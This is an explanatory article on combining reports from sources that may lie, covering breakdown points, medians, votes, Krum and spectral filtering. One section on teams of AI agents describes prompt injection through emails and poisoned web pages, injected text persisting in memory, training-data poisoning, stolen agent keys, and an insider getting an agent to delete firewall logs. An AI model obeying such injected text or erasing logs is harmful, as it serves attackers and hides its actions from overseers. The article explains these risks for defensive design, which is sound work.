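# Robust aggregation when some information sources are adversarial

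## The setting: combining reports when some sources may lie

Robust aggregation is the problem of combining reports from many sources into one answer when some sources may be lying. It comes up wherever people rely on several imperfect sources instead of one trusted source. An engineer fits three sensors to an aircraft because any one might fail; a company pays strangers online to label photographs and compares their answers; a developer puts the same question to five AI systems and takes the most common reply. Statisticians, computer scientists and security researchers have all worked on the problem, and each field uses its own terms.

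A *source* is anything that delivers a report, such as a person, a sensor, a computer, a document, or an AI agent (a language model that can take actions through software). An *aggregation rule* is a fixed procedure that turns all the reports into one estimate, label or decision. The mean and the majority vote are both aggregation rules. If n sources send reports x₁, …, xₙ, the receiver computes A(x₁, …, xₙ), where A is the rule. Of the n sources, f are *adversarial*, meaning they may send anything, including lies they have coordinated with one another. The receiver does not know which sources are adversarial. The adversarial share is ε = f/n. For example, if a saboteur controls two of the seven thermometers in a cold store, then n = 7, f = 2 and ε is about 0.29.

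The other n − f sources are *honest*, meaning only that they follow the procedure's rules. A thermometer that reads half a degree high is honest, and so is a doctor who misreads a scan. Computer scientists call an adversarial source Byzantine, after an allegory about treacherous generals made famous by *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses "Byzantine" more broadly, for both AI agents that break the protocol and agents that follow it but get the answer wrong. It also calls every non-adversarial agent honest, so a weak model that keeps miscalculating is both honest and Byzantine in that paper, but only an honest source with a high error rate in the stricter usage.

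### Four kinds of bad source

Some bad sources merely go silent, like a thermometer whose battery dies. *The power of the adversary* (Abraham, 2019), a guide to the assumptions behind distributed computing, distinguishes a crash, where the source stops for good, from an omission, where only some messages get through. Silence is the mildest of the failures, but a receiver can notice it only by setting a deadline, because until it passes, a missing report looks the same as a late one.

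A noisy source sends reports that scatter around the truth, like a thermometer that reads anywhere within two degrees of the real temperature. Each reading still carries some information, and when many such thermometers err independently, their errors partly cancel.

An uninformative source sends reports that are unrelated to the truth. In crowdsourcing, where a company pays many people small sums to label data, such a labeller is called a *spammer* and is typically somebody who clicks at random to finish quickly. The literature review in *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) describes a disagreement over the definition: some researchers hold that spammers act with intent and show repeated patterns, while others hold that they assign labels at random. Defining a spammer by information alone avoids the dispute, since a person who answers "cat" to every photograph is as useless as one who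 tosses a coin, whatever the motive. Identifying spammers in practice is harder because genuine labellers sometimes fail attention checks for innocent reasons, and a filter can remove these useful people.

Adversarial sources do the most damage when they collude. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulates spammers who each pick a label at random, and colluders who all give the same randomly chosen label. A single colluder's answers are as uninformative as a spammer's, but colluders do more damage because their answers agree. Suppose thirteen people vote on whether a photograph of a wolf shows a wolf or a dog, and the ten honest voters split six to four for "wolf". If the other three each toss a coin, "dog" wins only when all three tosses come up "dog", a one in eight chance. If the three share a single coin toss, the chance rises to one in two. If they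 know the right answer and all deliberately vote "dog", then "dog" always wins.

Abraham orders the types of corruption so that each includes the ones before it. An adversarial source can go silent whenever that helps, and it can imitate noise. A rule that tolerates f adversarial sources therefore also tolerates f sources with any milder fault, which is why theorists often assume that faulty sources are adversarial. Under this assumption, though, the designer may need more sources, or more rounds of messages, than the likely faults would justify.

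### What a guarantee can rest on

A robustness guarantee means that if certain assumptions about the sources and the adversary hold, the output stays close to the truth, or all the honest participants end with the same value. These guarantees rely mainly on six assumptions, and few need all of them.

The most common assumption is a known bound on f, the number of sources that lie. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, give their algorithm the share ε of reports that are corrupted but don't identify those reports. They add that the algorithm doesn't need to be given ε in their problem, because it can compute the largest share it could tolerate with the number of reports it has. The bound can therefore be a design limit rather than an estimate of how many sources lie, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real number exceeds it. In a network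 where each participant hears only from its neighbours, the bound can be local. Lee and colleagues assume that no reliable agent has more than F bad neighbours, which constrains where the bad agents are as well as how many there are.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that classical guarantees, which assume such a bound, don't apply to teams of AI agents because the compromised share can grow as one agent infects another. This is too strong. A guarantee for up to f adversarial sources allows their number to grow as long as it never exceeds f, so an increase from one to two is no problem if f is three. The objection holds if nothing stops the spread, because then no bound smaller than n, the total number of sources, is defensible.

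Counting sources assumes that each has only one identity. If one liar holds four of the seven accounts in a vote, a receiver who counts accounts faces four lying sources (f = 4). *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) calls this a Sybil attack.

Many guarantees also assume that honest sources stay honest. Abraham contrasts a fixed adversary, which keeps the sources it has corrupted, with a mobile one, which can release some and take over others as long as it never holds more than f at a time. Over a long procedure, a mobile adversary can make every source lie at some point without ever exceeding that bound. A receiver that bases trust on past behaviour may then have little evidence about which sources are honest now.

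Statistical methods usually need honest errors to be independent. The version in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) has two parts: honest labellers do better than chance, and their answers are conditionally independent given the true label. In symbols, for true label y and labellers i and j,

P(xᵢ, xⱼ | y) = P(xᵢ | y) · P(xⱼ | y).

Labellers' errors are conditionally independent if, given an item's true label, learning that one labeller got it wrong doesn't change the probability that another did. A blurred photograph violates this condition because labellers tend to make the same mistake on it.

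The results can be serious even without an adversary. On 5 November 2014, two sensors measuring an Airbus A321's angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, stuck at similar wrong values. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* gives the false reading as 4.5°, just above the 4.2° at which a protective system activated at that speed and lowered the nose. A third sensor was working correctly, but the flight computer rejected its readings because it was programmed to treat two similar values as correct. That rule makes sense if sensors fail separately, but these two had failed together.

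Guarantees differ, too, in whether the adversary must choose in advance or may choose as it goes. Part of this concerns whom to corrupt. A briber who has to pay jurors before the trial is static, in Abraham's terms, while one who can watch the deliberation and then approach whoever is wavering is adaptive. The other part concerns what the corrupted sources report, and here Canonne and colleagues distinguish three models:

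- In Huber contamination, each report has probability ε of coming from a distribution that the adversary picked beforehand, independently of all the other reports. The adversary cannot match one lie to another.
- An oblivious adversary can coordinate its lies but must commit to them before it sees any honest report.
- An adaptive adversary reads all the honest reports, then chooses which εn of them to overwrite and with what.

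*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) divides the adaptive case further, according to whether the adversary may add, delete or replace reports. Even Canonne and colleagues' oblivious adversary knows the aggregation rule, so keeping the rule secret doesn't count as a defence. Hiding the honest reports from the adversary might help in problems where an adaptive adversary can do more harm than an oblivious one. In a procedure that runs in rounds, an adversary that sends its messages last can see honest messages before choosing its own. Abraham calls an adversary "rushing" if it can read the messages that reach its sources in a round before it sends its own.

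Finally, the receiver may need to know who sent each report. If an adversary can send messages in an honest source's name, the number of sources it controls no longer limits the number of reports it can falsify. Digital signatures help, assuming the adversary lacks the computing power to forge them and has not stolen the keys. Key theft is a realistic worry for AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes attackers stealing keys that organisations protect poorly or share among agents, then acting under a trusted agent's identity. OWASP (2025), a list of risks from a non-profit software security foundation, has a separate entry for forged messages between agents.

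### Accuracy and agreement

*Accuracy* is how close the aggregate is to the truth. *Agreement* means that all honest participants end with the same value. They can agree on a value that is far from the truth, or each end close to the truth with slightly different values.

In the cold store example, suppose two controllers each read all seven thermometers. A technician has calibrated every thermometer against the same faulty reference, so all seven show 4 °C when the air is at 9 °C. Both controllers record 4 °C, so they agree but are five degrees too low. Now suppose the thermometers are accurate to a tenth of a degree, the temperature is rising, and the compressor should start at 8 °C. One controller reads 7.9 °C and leaves the compressor off. The other reads 8.1 °C a few seconds later and switches it on, although both readings are accurate. Lamport and colleagues describe a similar case,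 in which two processors read a clock while it is advancing. A malicious sensor can cause the same split by *equivocation*, sending different values to different recipients.

A single receiver has no one else to agree with, so its only problem is accuracy. When several computers must act together, agreement may matter more. For example, if two payments reach a shared ledger at nearly the same moment, either order might be acceptable as long as every copy of the ledger has the same one. However, agreement does not improve a bad input, and the computers can all agree on a meaningless number.

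Accuracy also requires a correct answer to compare reports against. Lee and colleagues assume that every question has exactly one, which is reasonable for mathematics problems but much less so when people label jokes as offensive or harmless. *Balancing Quality and Variation* cites several studies according to which a single true label is an oversimplification for many tasks. On such questions, a rule that distrusts anyone who disagrees with the majority may treat a sincere minority the same way as a group of liars.

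### Teams of AI agents

The same model also applies, imperfectly, to teams of AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model inside software that runs it in a loop. On each pass, the agent plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser or a file system, and observes the outcome. A team, or multi-agent system, contains at least two agents that can affect what each other does or knows, through messages or just a file they both edit. In many designs, an *orchestrator* assigns the tasks, routes the messages and often produces the final answer. Commercial coding tools work this way, with worker agents handling parts of a job in parallel. Outside coding tools, Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that organisations had plenty of agents but rarely connected them by design. Lee and colleagues study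 teams with no orchestrator, in which each agent reads its neighbours' answers and revises its own.

In aggregation terms, the workers are sources and the orchestrator applies the rule. This description is exact if the orchestrator is ordinary code that counts votes. If it is a language model that reads seven replies and writes a conclusion, the rule is only loosely fixed, because language models can respond differently to small changes in wording, and text inside one reply may change how the orchestrator weighs the others. A bound on the number of adversarial workers doesn't cover the orchestrator, and an adversary who controls it can ignore every honest worker.

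A *compromised agent* is one that serves an adversary's goal. The simplest way to compromise an agent is to give it malicious instructions. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, so it deletes the logs. Another way is *prompt injection*, in which the adversary places text in the agent's input and the agent follows it as an instruction. This is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the data it processes as one stream of text. For example, a phishing email can contain text that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

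An adversary can reach the agent indirectly by placing an instruction in a web page or document that a search later brings into the agent's input. If the agent stores the text in its memory, the effect can outlast the original task. An adversary can also corrupt the training data, which biases the model before anybody deploys it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that in August 2026, OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications put prompt injection first for the third year running. The number of recorded incidents was fairly low, so the ranking reflects practitioners' fears more than recorded attacks.

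A compromised agent can be hard to identify from outside. It keeps its name, keys and access, and it may do its ordinary work well most of the time. Odd answers are weak evidence of compromise, because honest language models also vary from one run to the next. These routes to compromise also make it harder to justify a bound on f. Seven agents that use the same search tool may all read the same poisoned page, and if all seven obey it, f goes from zero to seven at once. If the seven agents are copies of one tampered model, f is seven from the start.

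## How large a lying share a mean, a median or a vote can bear

Suppose that eleven thermometers in a cold store read 3.6, 3.7, 3.8, 3.9, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4 °C. The mean is 4.0 °C, and so is the median, the sixth value in order of size. If an adversary takes over the thermometer that reads 4.4 and reports 1,104.4 instead, the mean rises to 104 °C. Each report has a weight of one eleventh in the mean, so an adversary can raise the mean by one degree by raising its own report by eleven. Anyone who controls one report and knows the others can set the mean to any value.

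The median is much harder to move. An adversary who controls five thermometers does the most damage by taking over the five coldest and reporting 1,000 from each. The six remaining honest readings run from 4.0 to 4.4, so the median, the sixth value in order, is now 4.4, which is 0.4 degrees too high but still inside the honest range. Five false readings can never push the median outside that range. At least six of the eleven readings are at or below the median and at least six are at or above it, so each group must include an honest one. If the adversary also reports 1,000 from a sixth thermometer, the median becomes 1,000.

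### The breakdown point

The *breakdown point* of an aggregation rule is the smallest adversarial share that can push its output arbitrarily far. Formally, for a set X of n reports and a rule A, let b(m) be the largest possible value of |A(X′) − A(X)| when X′ differs from X in at most m reports. The breakdown point is m/n for the smallest m that makes b(m) infinite. For eleven reports, it is 1/11 for the mean and 6/11 for the median, and as n grows these values approach 0 and 1/2. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, instead uses the largest share that a rule tolerates, which gives 0 for the mean and 5/11 for the median.

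Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of “Breakdown and Groups” by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalls introducing the breakdown point in a 1968 doctoral thesis, for the limit of infinitely many reports. Hampel had used a straight line to approximate how a rule responds to a little contamination, and wanted some indication of how much contamination there could be before the approximation stopped being useful. David Donoho and Peter Huber's 1983 paper became a standard reference for the version that applies to a finite number of reports.

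The *trimmed mean* drops the k lowest and k highest reports and averages the rest, so k = 0 gives the mean and, with eleven reports, k = 5 gives the median. With k = 2, if the adversary replaces the two coldest readings with 1,000, trimming removes both lies and the output is 4.14 °C. If it replaces the three coldest, one lie remains and the output is 146 °C. In large samples, trimming a share α from each end gives a breakdown point of α.

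Using the median to guard against liars wastes information when everyone is honest. If honest errors follow a normal distribution, the median's variance in large samples is π/2 times the mean's, so the median of 157 reports is about as precise as the mean of 100. *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Huber 1992, a reprint of a 1964 paper) studies rules between the two. The best-known one penalises a report by its squared distance from the estimate when that distance is small, and by the plain distance when it is large, which limits the influence of any one report. Loh proves that this rule has the lowest possible worst-case variance within a broad class of rules if the bad reports fall symmetrically around the truth, an assumption that fails when the liars all want the answer to be higher.

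Deleting suspicious reports and averaging the rest can fail because several false reports can mask one another. Suppose the receiver drops any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean. If one of the eleven reports is 1,000, it is just over three standard deviations from the mean, so the receiver drops it. If two are 1,000, they inflate the standard deviation so much that each is only about two standard deviations from the mean, and the receiver keeps both.

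### Why one half is the ceiling

No rule for combining numbers can do better than the median's breakdown point of about one half, unless the receiver has something besides the reports to go on. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, illustrate this with six reports:

1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ.

In one world, the truth is near 1.5, the first three sources are honest, and the other three report the same pattern shifted up by λ. In another, the truth is near 1.5 + λ and the first three sources lie. The receiver gets the same six numbers in both worlds, so any rule gives the same output (or the same distribution of outputs, if it uses chance). That output cannot be closer than λ/2 to both truths, and the adversary can make λ as large as it likes. An adversary with fewer than half the sources cannot copy the whole honest group. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean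 Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) describes the same limit for normally distributed data, where two different means can generate the same corrupted reports once the lying share exceeds one half.

Davies and Gather prove the ceiling for translation-equivariant rules, where adding a constant to every report adds the same constant to the output. They need a restriction like this because a rule that ignores the reports and always answers "4 °C" never moves, so it has a breakdown point of 1. Judging rules by their error also deals with this case, since "4 °C" is off by 26 °C when the store is at 30 °C.

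The argument also requires the two groups to match exactly. If the fourth report is 1.51 + λ instead of 1.5 + λ, they don't, and a specially built rule could tell them apart. Hampel guesses that such a rule would have a breakdown point of about 0.005 under a definition that also allows small errors in every reading. That seems right for practical purposes, because a rule that depends on a difference of 0.01 is no use with thermometers that round to the nearest tenth.

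The limit of one half applies when the receiver has no prior reason to trust some sources more than others. If an engineer calibrated one thermometer last week and keeps it in a locked case, the receiver has such a reason and can follow that thermometer against ten others. But the guarantee then depends entirely on that one source. A weighted median is a compromise that tolerates liars as long as they hold less than half of the total weight, so it helps only if the weights reflect real differences in trustworthiness.

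These limits also assume that the receiver cannot check an answer. If ten people give false combinations for a safe and one gives the true combination, the receiver can try all eleven. Knowing something about the truth in advance is a weaker kind of check. Davies and Gather note that a receiver that knows the range of possible values can achieve a breakdown point of 1, but its error can still be large. If a cold store can only be between −30 and 40 °C, an output within that range cannot be infinitely wrong, but it can be wrong by up to 70 degrees, and liars can still imitate any temperature in the range. A better measure for such cases is the δ-breakdown point in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015), which is the smallest adversarial share that can cause an error of at least δ. The receiver sets δ to the smallest error that matters for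 its purpose.

Finally, the receiver has to give a single answer. A receiver who may reply "either about 1.5 or about 1.5 + λ" is right in both worlds, and methods that work when honest sources are a minority start from this idea. If several receivers must agree and a source can tell each of them something different, the limit falls from one half to one third unless the sources sign their messages.

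### How far lies can shift a median

A median that has not broken down can still be badly wrong. The usual way to calculate by how much is Huber's *contamination model*, which in symbols is

F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εH,

where F is the distribution of each report, F₀ that of honest reports and H the adversary's. Because ε is a probability, the number of lies varies. With eleven reports and ε = 0.4, six or more of them are lies about a quarter of the time, and the median can then be anywhere. The results below therefore describe large numbers of reports, where the share of lies is close to ε.

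Suppose honest reports follow a normal distribution centred on the truth, with standard deviation σ, and the adversary places all its reports far above it. Half of all reports lie below the median, and all of those are honest. If the median is b above the truth, then (1 − ε)Φ(b/σ) = 1/2, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Solving for b gives

b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε)))σ.

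*Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) assumes an adaptive adversary, which can do more harm because it sees the honest reports first. It can replace the lowest honest reports with very high ones. This moves the median up to the 1/2 + ε quantile of the original honest reports, a shift of Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε)σ.

| Adversarial share ε | Shift when lies come from a fixed distribution | Shift when the adversary picks which reports to overwrite |
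|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14σ | 0.25σ |
| 0.2 | 0.32σ | 0.52σ |
| 0.3 | 0.57σ | 0.84σ |
| 0.4 | 0.97σ | 1.28σ |
| 0.49 | 2.06σ | 2.33σ |

For small ε, the first kind of shift is close to 1.25εσ. This linear approximation gives 0.125σ at ε = 0.1, which is nearly right, but 0.5σ at ε = 0.4, which is about half the true value. This fits Hampel's rule of thumb that such approximations are very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable somewhat beyond half of it.

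Collecting more reports does not reduce the shift if the adversarial share stays the same. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) describes the median's error as the sum of a chance term that shrinks as n grows and a term from the lies that does not, a pattern common to many robust rules. At ε = 0.1 the two terms are about equal with a hundred reports, so a receiver who already has several hundred gains more from excluding a few liars than from recruiting more sources. The shift goes to infinity as ε approaches one half, but slowly. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) shows that the median's error grows no faster than a constant times σ√log(e/(1 − 2ε)), where e is the base of natural logarithms.

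Loh proves that no translation-equivariant rule has a smaller worst-case bias than the median under Huber's model. This is because the adversary can produce the same distribution, symmetric around b, by adding high reports when the truth is 0 or low reports when the truth is 2b. Any single answer is then wrong by at least b in one of the two cases. The lies don't need to be extreme, since they fill the gap between two overlapping groups of plausible readings. A receiver looking for outliers may see nothing odd.

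### Votes when honest voters make mistakes

A vote between two options fails when the majority picks the wrong one, rather than when an adversary can push the output towards infinity. If honest voters never erred, the limit on the lying share would be one half, as for the median. Honest errors lower this limit because they add to the adversary's votes.

Start with no adversary. The Condorcet jury theorem, which *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) derives from the law of large numbers, concerns voters who are each right with the same probability p > 1/2 and who err independently. As their number grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1. Now let a share ε of the voters know the right answer and vote against it. In a large vote, the share of correct votes is close to (1 − ε)p, and the majority is right only if this exceeds one half,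 so

ε < 1 − 1/(2p).

A majority vote can bear a lying share of about 44% when each honest source is right with probability p = 0.9. The limit falls to 29% at p = 0.7, 17% at p = 0.6 and 2% at p = 0.51.

A small panel can do poorly even when its share of liars is well below the limit. Eleven honest voters with p = 0.7 reach the right majority 92% of the time. If two of them become liars, ε is only 0.18, but six of the nine remaining honest voters must be right, which happens 73% of the time, barely better than one honest voter. With 200 liars among 1,100 voters, ε is the same, but the majority is almost always right because the share of honest voters who are right stays close to 70%.

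Changing the rule does not raise the limit. Suppose each voter is a liar with probability ε = 1 − 1/(2p). Each vote is then right with probability one half, so the votes are distributed like independent tosses of a fair coin, whichever option is correct. No rule that uses only these votes can do better than guessing without them. The receiver would need other information, such as the voters' past records.

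The limit also assumes that the liars know the truth. In *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013), each sensor sends a single bit, and adversarial sensors can only falsify their own noisy observation. Here the adversary needs half of the sensors to make the reports worthless. If every sensor has accuracy p and the adversarial ones always flip their bit, the share of correct reports is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which stays above one half while ε is below one half. At p = 0.7, an adversary needs 29% of the votes if it knows the answer and 50% if its observations are only as accurate as those of the honest sensors.

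### The best rule for a single round of expert opinions

The vote limit above assumes that honest voters make independent mistakes. Guo and Kong (2025) drop that assumption in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* and look for the best rule for a receiver who consults n experts once and has no past record for them. Each expert answers yes or no. The honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in any way. The f adversarial experts know the truth, see the honest reports and collude. The receiver knows f.

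Guo and Kong score a rule by its *regret*, which is its expected loss minus that of an ideal receiver who sees only the honest reports and knows exactly how they relate to the truth. They look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. Worst-case loss would not separate good rules from bad ones, because every rule does badly if the experts know nothing.

When the loss is the absolute difference between the output and the truth (coded as 0 or 1), the best rule is a trimmed mean. The receiver discards the f lowest and f highest reports and takes the share of yes answers among the rest. If seven of eleven experts say yes and f = 2, the output is 5/7, or about 0.71. A receiver who must answer yes or no does best by following a randomly chosen report from those that remain.

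Following one expert chosen at random protects against badly correlated honest errors, which can mislead a majority vote. Eleven honest experts who each get 10 out of 100 questions wrong make 110 errors in total. If six experts are wrong together each time, those errors can produce a wrong majority on 18 questions. Following a random expert gives an expected 10 wrong answers however the errors fall. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) cites a proof that, without adversaries, following one random expert is the unique optimal rule for such decisions when there are many experts.

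The regret of Guo and Kong's rule is

(1 − ε)q/(1 − 2ε),

where q is the probability that a single honest expert is wrong. For q = 0.1 it is 0.10 with no adversary, 0.11 at ε = 0.1, 0.18 at ε = 0.3 and 0.30 at ε = 0.4. The number of experts does not appear in the formula, so under the worst correlation a large panel is no better than a small one. The result holds only up to a certain adversarial share. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and honest experts have accuracy p on either, that share is again 1 − 1/(2p), where the regret reaches one half. Above it, the best rule ignores the experts and always gives the same answer.

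In practice the receiver has to guess f. Guo and Kong state that regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in this guess, but their formula gives a negative regret in some cases where the receiver trims too little, which cannot be right. Recalculating from their definitions for 100 experts, 10 of them adversarial, with q = 0.1, gives a regret of 0.19 for trimming no reports, 0.11 for trimming 10 from each end, and 0.13 for trimming 20. At least in this example, overestimating the number of liars is safer than underestimating it.

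The best rule also depends on the loss function. Under squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it depends on how likely each answer was beforehand and how accurate the honest experts are. A receiver who knows neither can do no better than answer 1/2 every time, even with no adversary.

These are worst-case results, and errors in practice may do less damage. Guo and Kong trained 100 image classifiers on random subsets of the same data, each about 85 to 90% accurate, and had them decide whether a picture belonged to a given class. They then added adversarial classifiers that always opposed the honest majority. Majority voting and the randomised trimmed rule both stayed at about 96% accuracy, while following one random classifier without trimming did poorly. When the added classifiers were few and answered at random, plain averaging did better under squared error than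 the worst-case rule, which was too cautious. So the case for randomising depends on correlations that this experiment did not produce.

The equal-accuracy assumption is harder to drop. Guo and Kong show that if experts can report probabilities, and some honest experts know the answer while others know nothing, one adversary can make every rule useless on a yes-or-no question. Suppose one informed expert reports 100% for yes, the adversary reports 100% for no, and everyone else reports 50%. The receiver cannot tell which of the two confident experts is honest, even after adding a thousand honest experts who report 50%.

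## Reports with many dimensions, and learning from poisoned contributions

In the examples so far, each report was a single number or a vote, but many reports are long lists of numbers. For example, a computer that helps to train a neural network sends one number for each of the network's adjustable parameters, of which there may be billions. A list of d numbers can be treated as a point in a space with d dimensions. If the receiver takes the median of each coordinate separately, small lies add up to a large error as d grows, even though no single false report looks unusual.

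Suppose each report has d = 10,000 coordinates, honest errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and a tenth of the sources are adversarial. As the previous section explained, falsely high reports from a tenth of the sources shift a median by 0.14σ. The adversary can cause that shift in every coordinate, so by Pythagoras's theorem the vector of coordinate medians is √10,000 × 0.14σ = 14σ from the truth.

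To do this, each adversarial source only has to report a value one σ too high in every coordinate. Its report is then 100σ from the truth, but so is a typical honest report, because small errors in ten thousand coordinates add up in the same way. A receiver who deletes the most distant reports would remove as many honest reports as adversarial ones.

### Medians in many dimensions

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. In one dimension it is the ordinary median. Each report pulls the estimate towards itself with the same force however far away it is, so a lie a million σ away has no more influence than one at 100σ, and the breakdown point is still about one half. Unlike the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Two people who draw the same map with different grids can get different coordinate-wise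 medians.

However, the geometric median is still vulnerable to lies that all point the same way. In the example, the honest reports surround the truth and their pulls on it nearly cancel, while the lies all pull in one direction. An estimate that has drifted a distance b feels an average pull back from the honest reports of about b/√(b² + dσ²). This balances the lies when

(1 − ε) · b/√(b² + dσ²) = ε,

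which gives b ≈ 11σ. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, note that both medians can have errors of order ε√d, even with unlimited reports.

A much smaller error is possible in principle. The receiver can project the reports onto a line in any direction and take their median, which is off by about εσ. A point that agrees well with these medians in every direction has an error of order εsigma, whatever the dimension. The Tukey median is built on this idea, but nobody knows a fast way to compute it, and the number of directions a direct search must check grows exponentially with d. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) describes this tension between robustness and fast computation as a long-standing frustration in the field.

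### Filtering out the lies that matter

Two papers from 2016 found ways around the problem: *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, by Diakonikolas, Kane and four colleagues, and a paper by Lai, Rao and Vempala. Both use the fact that the receiver doesn't have to find every lie. Lies that point in random directions mostly cancel, so only lies that push the same way matter, and these noticeably raise the variance in that direction.

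If a share ε of lies moves the mean by δ in some direction, the lies must be δ/ε away from the truth in that direction on average. They then add at least ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the average squared distance from the truth in that direction. In the example, the lies move the mean by 10σ along the diagonal, the direction in which all coordinates rise together. Each lie is only one standard deviation too high in any single coordinate, but it is 100 standard deviations out along the diagonal, so the variance along the diagonal is about 900σ² instead of σ². Lies that moved the mean by only 0.1σ would add about 0.1σ², so they would be much harder to notice, but they would also do little harm.

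The receiver doesn't know in advance which direction to check. The *spectral filter* finds it as follows:

1. Delete any reports that are much farther from the rest than honest errors could explain.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining reports. The covariance matrix gives the variance in every direction.
3. Find the direction with the largest variance, which is the matrix's top eigenvector.
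4. If that variance is close to what honest reports would produce, stop and output the mean.
5. Otherwise, project the reports onto that direction, delete or down-weight the most extreme ones, and return to step 2.

Step 5 inevitably removes some honest reports. For normally distributed data, Diakonikolas and Kane set the cut-off at a distance beyond which there are far more reports than a normal distribution would produce. At least two thirds of the reports beyond it are lies, so each pass leaves a cleaner set. A randomised version works under weaker assumptions and deletes each report with a probability proportional to its squared distance along the suspicious direction.

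Lai, Rao and Vempala's method instead splits the directions into two halves by variance. Lies can shift the mean only slightly in the low-variance half, so the receiver uses the ordinary mean there and repeats the procedure on the other half. For normal data, the method's error bound is larger than the filter's by a factor of √log d, which is about three when d = 10,000.

The filter's error depends on what the receiver can assume about honest reports. The table leaves out constant factors.

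| Assumption about honest reports | Error of the filter | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with known variance σ² in every direction | σε√log(1/ε) | σε |
| Tails no heavier than normal, with known variance σ² in every direction | σε√log(1/ε) | σε√log(1/ε) |
| Variance of at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | σ√ε |

None of these errors grows with d. At ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 0.15σ for the first two rows and 0.32σ for the third. Under the third assumption, coordinate-wise medians and trimmed means can be off by σ√(εd), according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). At the same ε, that is about 32σ when d = 10,000.

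The third row has a larger error because rare honest reports can look like lies. If a share ε of honest reports is at distance σ/√ε from the rest, those reports add only about σ² to the variance but move the mean by σ√ε. A receiver who sees such a group can't tell whether it is honest or adversarial.

The filter also needs many reports, because it has to estimate the honest variance in every direction. The guarantee in the first two rows requires on the order of d/ε² reports, or about a million in the example. With only seventeen reports in 10,000 dimensions, each honest report creates a direction of large apparent variance, and the filter has no reliable estimate of the honest variance to compare it with.

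### Combining gradients

Distributed learning often has few sources and very long reports. To train a neural network, a computer calculates the rate at which the network's error would change as each parameter increases. The list of these rates is the gradient, and the computer repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. In the distributed version, a server sends the current parameters to n workers. Each worker computes a gradient from its own data and sends it back, and the server combines the gradients and takes the step. The server usually averages them. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one adversarial worker can then set the average to any vector.

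Selecting the report with the smallest total squared distance to all the others gives little protection, because two workers can collude. One can send a very distant vector, which pulls the average of all the reports away from the honest ones. The other can send exactly that average, which the server will select because the average always has the smallest total squared distance.

Blanchard and colleagues' rule, *Krum*, scores each report by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, so a distant accomplice no longer counts. The server uses the report with the lowest score, which must be close to at least some honest reports. The guarantee needs 2f + 2 < n, so at most seven of seventeen workers can be adversarial. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) relaxes this to f < n/2 by including one more neighbour in each score.

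Krum's original guarantee also requires honest workers to draw their data independently from the same distribution and to compute accurate gradients. With n = 17 and f = 4, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the true gradient to be almost ten times as long as the typical error in one worker's gradient. A worker can reduce its error by averaging over more data, but a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many examples. The condition must eventually fail if training goes well, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero as the network approaches its best parameters.

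Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, instead take the median or the trimmed mean of each coordinate. If each of n workers holds N examples from the same distribution, the trimmed mean leads to an error of order

ε/√N + 1/√(nN)

in the learned parameters, provided that the server trims at least a share ε from each end. For strongly convex problems, whose error surface is a single bowl, no method can improve on the way this depends on ε, n and N. More data per worker reduces the damage from lies as well as the random error, because honest gradients move closer together and leave less room for lies between them. But the formula leaves out d, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not handle it optimally.

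### Small lies repeated over many rounds

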